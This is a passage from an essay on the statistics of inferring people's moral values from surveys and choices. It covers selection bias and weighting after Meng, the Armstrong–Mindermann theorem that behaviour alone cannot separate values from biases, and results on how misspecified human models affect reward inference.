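The same problem occurs outside elections. Meng, in *Data Quantity, Quality, and Privacy*, cites a 2021 paper by Bradley, Sejdinovic and colleagues, which found that large unrepresentative surveys significantly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States.

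Election results and vaccination records eventually show the true figure, so researchers can then calculate the correlation between whether people respond to a survey and what they would answer. Surveys of moral views have no such check, and researchers can't calculate the correlation from the sample alone because everyone in it responded. The Moral Machine had about 2.3 million self-selected users, but nobody knows how large a random sample would be equally accurate on any of its questions.

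Without an election result to compare it with, researchers can check a large survey against a smaller random sample. If they put the same question to 1,000 people drawn at random, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal most five-point errors in the larger survey but few one-point errors. They also have to allow for people in the random sample who refuse to answer.

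A large self-selected dataset can still be more accurate than a small random survey if it covers enough of the population. Meng compares a random survey of 1% of a population, of whom 60% respond, with records that cover 80%. The records give the more accurate average unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. Surveys of moral views cover far less than 80% of a population.

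### What weighting can repair

Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Suppose a population is half young and half old, and 70% of the young and 50% of the old would give a kidney to Patient A. The true share is 60%. If 80% of respondents are young, the unweighted estimate is 66%. Giving each age group half of the total weight corrects the estimate to 60%.

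That calculation assumes that, within each age group, people who answered have the same views as people who didn't. Suppose instead that A's supporters in each group are more willing to respond, with a relative difference of 10%. The shares recorded for A become 72.1% among the young and 52.5% among the old, and the weighted estimate is 62.3%. Weighting by age removes only the error due to age. Also weighting by education and income would help only if they explained some of the remaining difference in willingness to respond.

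Weights also have a cost. Meng's formula for a weighted average is

error = remaining correlation × √((1 − *f* + *V*²)/*f*) × standard deviation

where *V* is the standard deviation of the respondents' weights divided by their average. If *V* is 1 and the sample covers a small part of the population, the middle term grows by a factor of about 1.4. The weights must therefore reduce the correlation by at least 29% before they improve the estimate at all. Very large weights are especially risky, because a few unusual respondents may then determine the result.

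Weighting each respondent by the inverse of their probability of responding would remove the selection error on average, but nobody knows those probabilities for a website open to anyone. Meng considers it unrealistic to expect estimated weights to reduce the correlation to the level of a random sample. For instance, the reweighting by Awad and colleagues could not correct for any effect of their respondents' interest in driverless cars or gruesome puzzles.

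The formula also treats every recorded answer as correct. It measures how far the sample's result is from what the whole population would have said to the same question, so any framing effect is an additional error.

### The same choices can fit opposite values

Even if everyone answered a survey with good questions, a researcher would still have to decide which choices express people's values. Consider a woman who donates money to save one named child when the same amount would have saved ten children whose names she doesn't know. She may believe that she has a special duty to someone whose story she has heard. Or she may value all the children equally and have let a vivid story distract her. Under the first explanation, a machine acting on her values should help the named child; under the second, it should help the ten.

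In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity applies to any behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

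The observer in the proof already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help. The following explanations predict the woman's choices equally well:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Children's lives, and especially those of children she has heard about | Usually picks what she values more |
| The exact opposite | Usually picks what she values less |
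| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses |
| Doing exactly what she does | Always picks what she values most |
| Not doing what she does | Always picks what she values least |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The second explanation in the table is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the values and the way of choosing. The last three are even simpler, because they need little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to include in some form.

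A realistic account is longer because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of their values would have to separate the effect of the number from how much they value each product. People disagree about what counts as irrational, even within one culture, so behaviour alone doesn't determine these details.

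The claim about the reversed explanation has a simple proof, as long as the programming language can express a reversal briefly. The claim that the realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But the reversed explanation is enough to show that favoring simpler explanations can't distinguish someone's values from their opposite.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same ambiguity. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B equal *k*(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the scores a person gives the two options and *k* describes how she turns values into choices. A person with *k* = 1 and a score gap of 1 chooses A 73% of the time. So does a person with *k* = −1 and a gap of −1, who values B more but tends to pick the option she values less. The usual model excludes the second person by assuming that *k* is positive.

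### How much a wrong model of error matters

That assumption is surely reasonable, since few people systematically pursue what they don't want. The obvious reply to the theorem is that we know a good deal about human error and should use it, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree. They note that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and that these judgements often match, so people must share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they specify which values are plausible and what counts as choosing well.

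Any assumption simple enough to use will be partly wrong, so we need to know how much damage small mistakes do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two results about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model of human behaviour can be almost correct and still lead to a huge error in the inferred values. For any dataset and any assumed model, one can construct a true pattern of behaviour that is almost identical to the model everywhere but produces such an error. This is done by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because real people have no reason to err in this way.

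Their good news requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards by at least an amount *c* as the value parameters change. Then

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/*c*) × average error of the behaviour model

The error on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving it also halves the limit on the left. The number of observations doesn't appear on the right, so only a better model of behaviour lowers that limit.

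For a Bradley-Terry model with a single weight, this curvature equals the information in an answer, so the guarantee is weakest when the answers are predictable. The limit on the error is more than five times as high at a score gap of 3 as at a gap of 0.

Hong and colleagues tested their conclusion with simple grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, using simulated biases and data from real players. Small errors in the behaviour model did not cause large errors in the inferred values. But the tasks had nothing to do with morality, and the theory assumes that the correct behaviour model would identify the true values. Hong and colleagues deliberately set aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. They conclude that an approximately correct account of human error is good enough under certain conditions, but their result does not provide a way to recognise such an account.

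A wrong account of how people make mistakes can do much more harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates many kinds of irrational behaviour. When the learning system knew which kind it was observing, the irrationality sometimes hindered learning and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming the standard model, in which people make mistakes at random but make serious ones less often, harmed learning far more than the differences between the kinds of irrationality did.

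One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward and missed a more valuable one further away. The standard model estimated that the nearby reward was worth almost as much to her as the distant one. The same mistake could happen in a survey about kidney patients. If respondents imagine only the first five years after a transplant, they will treat a patient who would gain 20 years like one who would gain five. A model that assumes random errors will then estimate that people place no value on the other 15 years, and a larger sample will only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate.

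### Combining different kinds of evidence

Another reply is that researchers can supplement choices with ratings, matching answers, statements of principle and reconsidered judgements. If two methods disagree, as choosing and matching did, at least one of them must be biased.

Disagreement between methods doesn't by itself show which of them are biased. Suppose the average answer under each method is the true value plus a bias specific to that method. With two methods, a researcher has two averages and three unknowns: the value and the two biases. Each further method adds one average and one unknown. The differences between the averages show only how the biases differ, so she can't detect an error that all the methods share. To estimate the true value, she has to assume something more, for instance that reconsidered judgements are unbiased or that the biases cancel out.

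Such assumptions can still be much more believable than those needed to interpret choices alone. It is easier to accept that people rarely endorse the opposite of their values after reflection than that every departure from a weighted sum is random. If methods with different weaknesses agree, a shared error also becomes less likely, though not impossible.

Asking people for their reasons seems the most direct way to separate values from mistakes. The woman who helped the named child might say that she considers all children equally important and regrets her choice. Judgements about reasons may also be steadier than judgements about cases. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect which features of a scenario people considered morally relevant.

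Yet what people say about themselves is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people often fail to notice their own biases. If the woman keeps choosing named children after saying that all children matter equally, her choices may be lapses from a sincere principle, or she may have stated the principle because it sounded fair. A researcher could show her the conflict and let her revise either one, but treating her revised answer as her real view assumes that people correct more mistakes than they introduce when they reflect.
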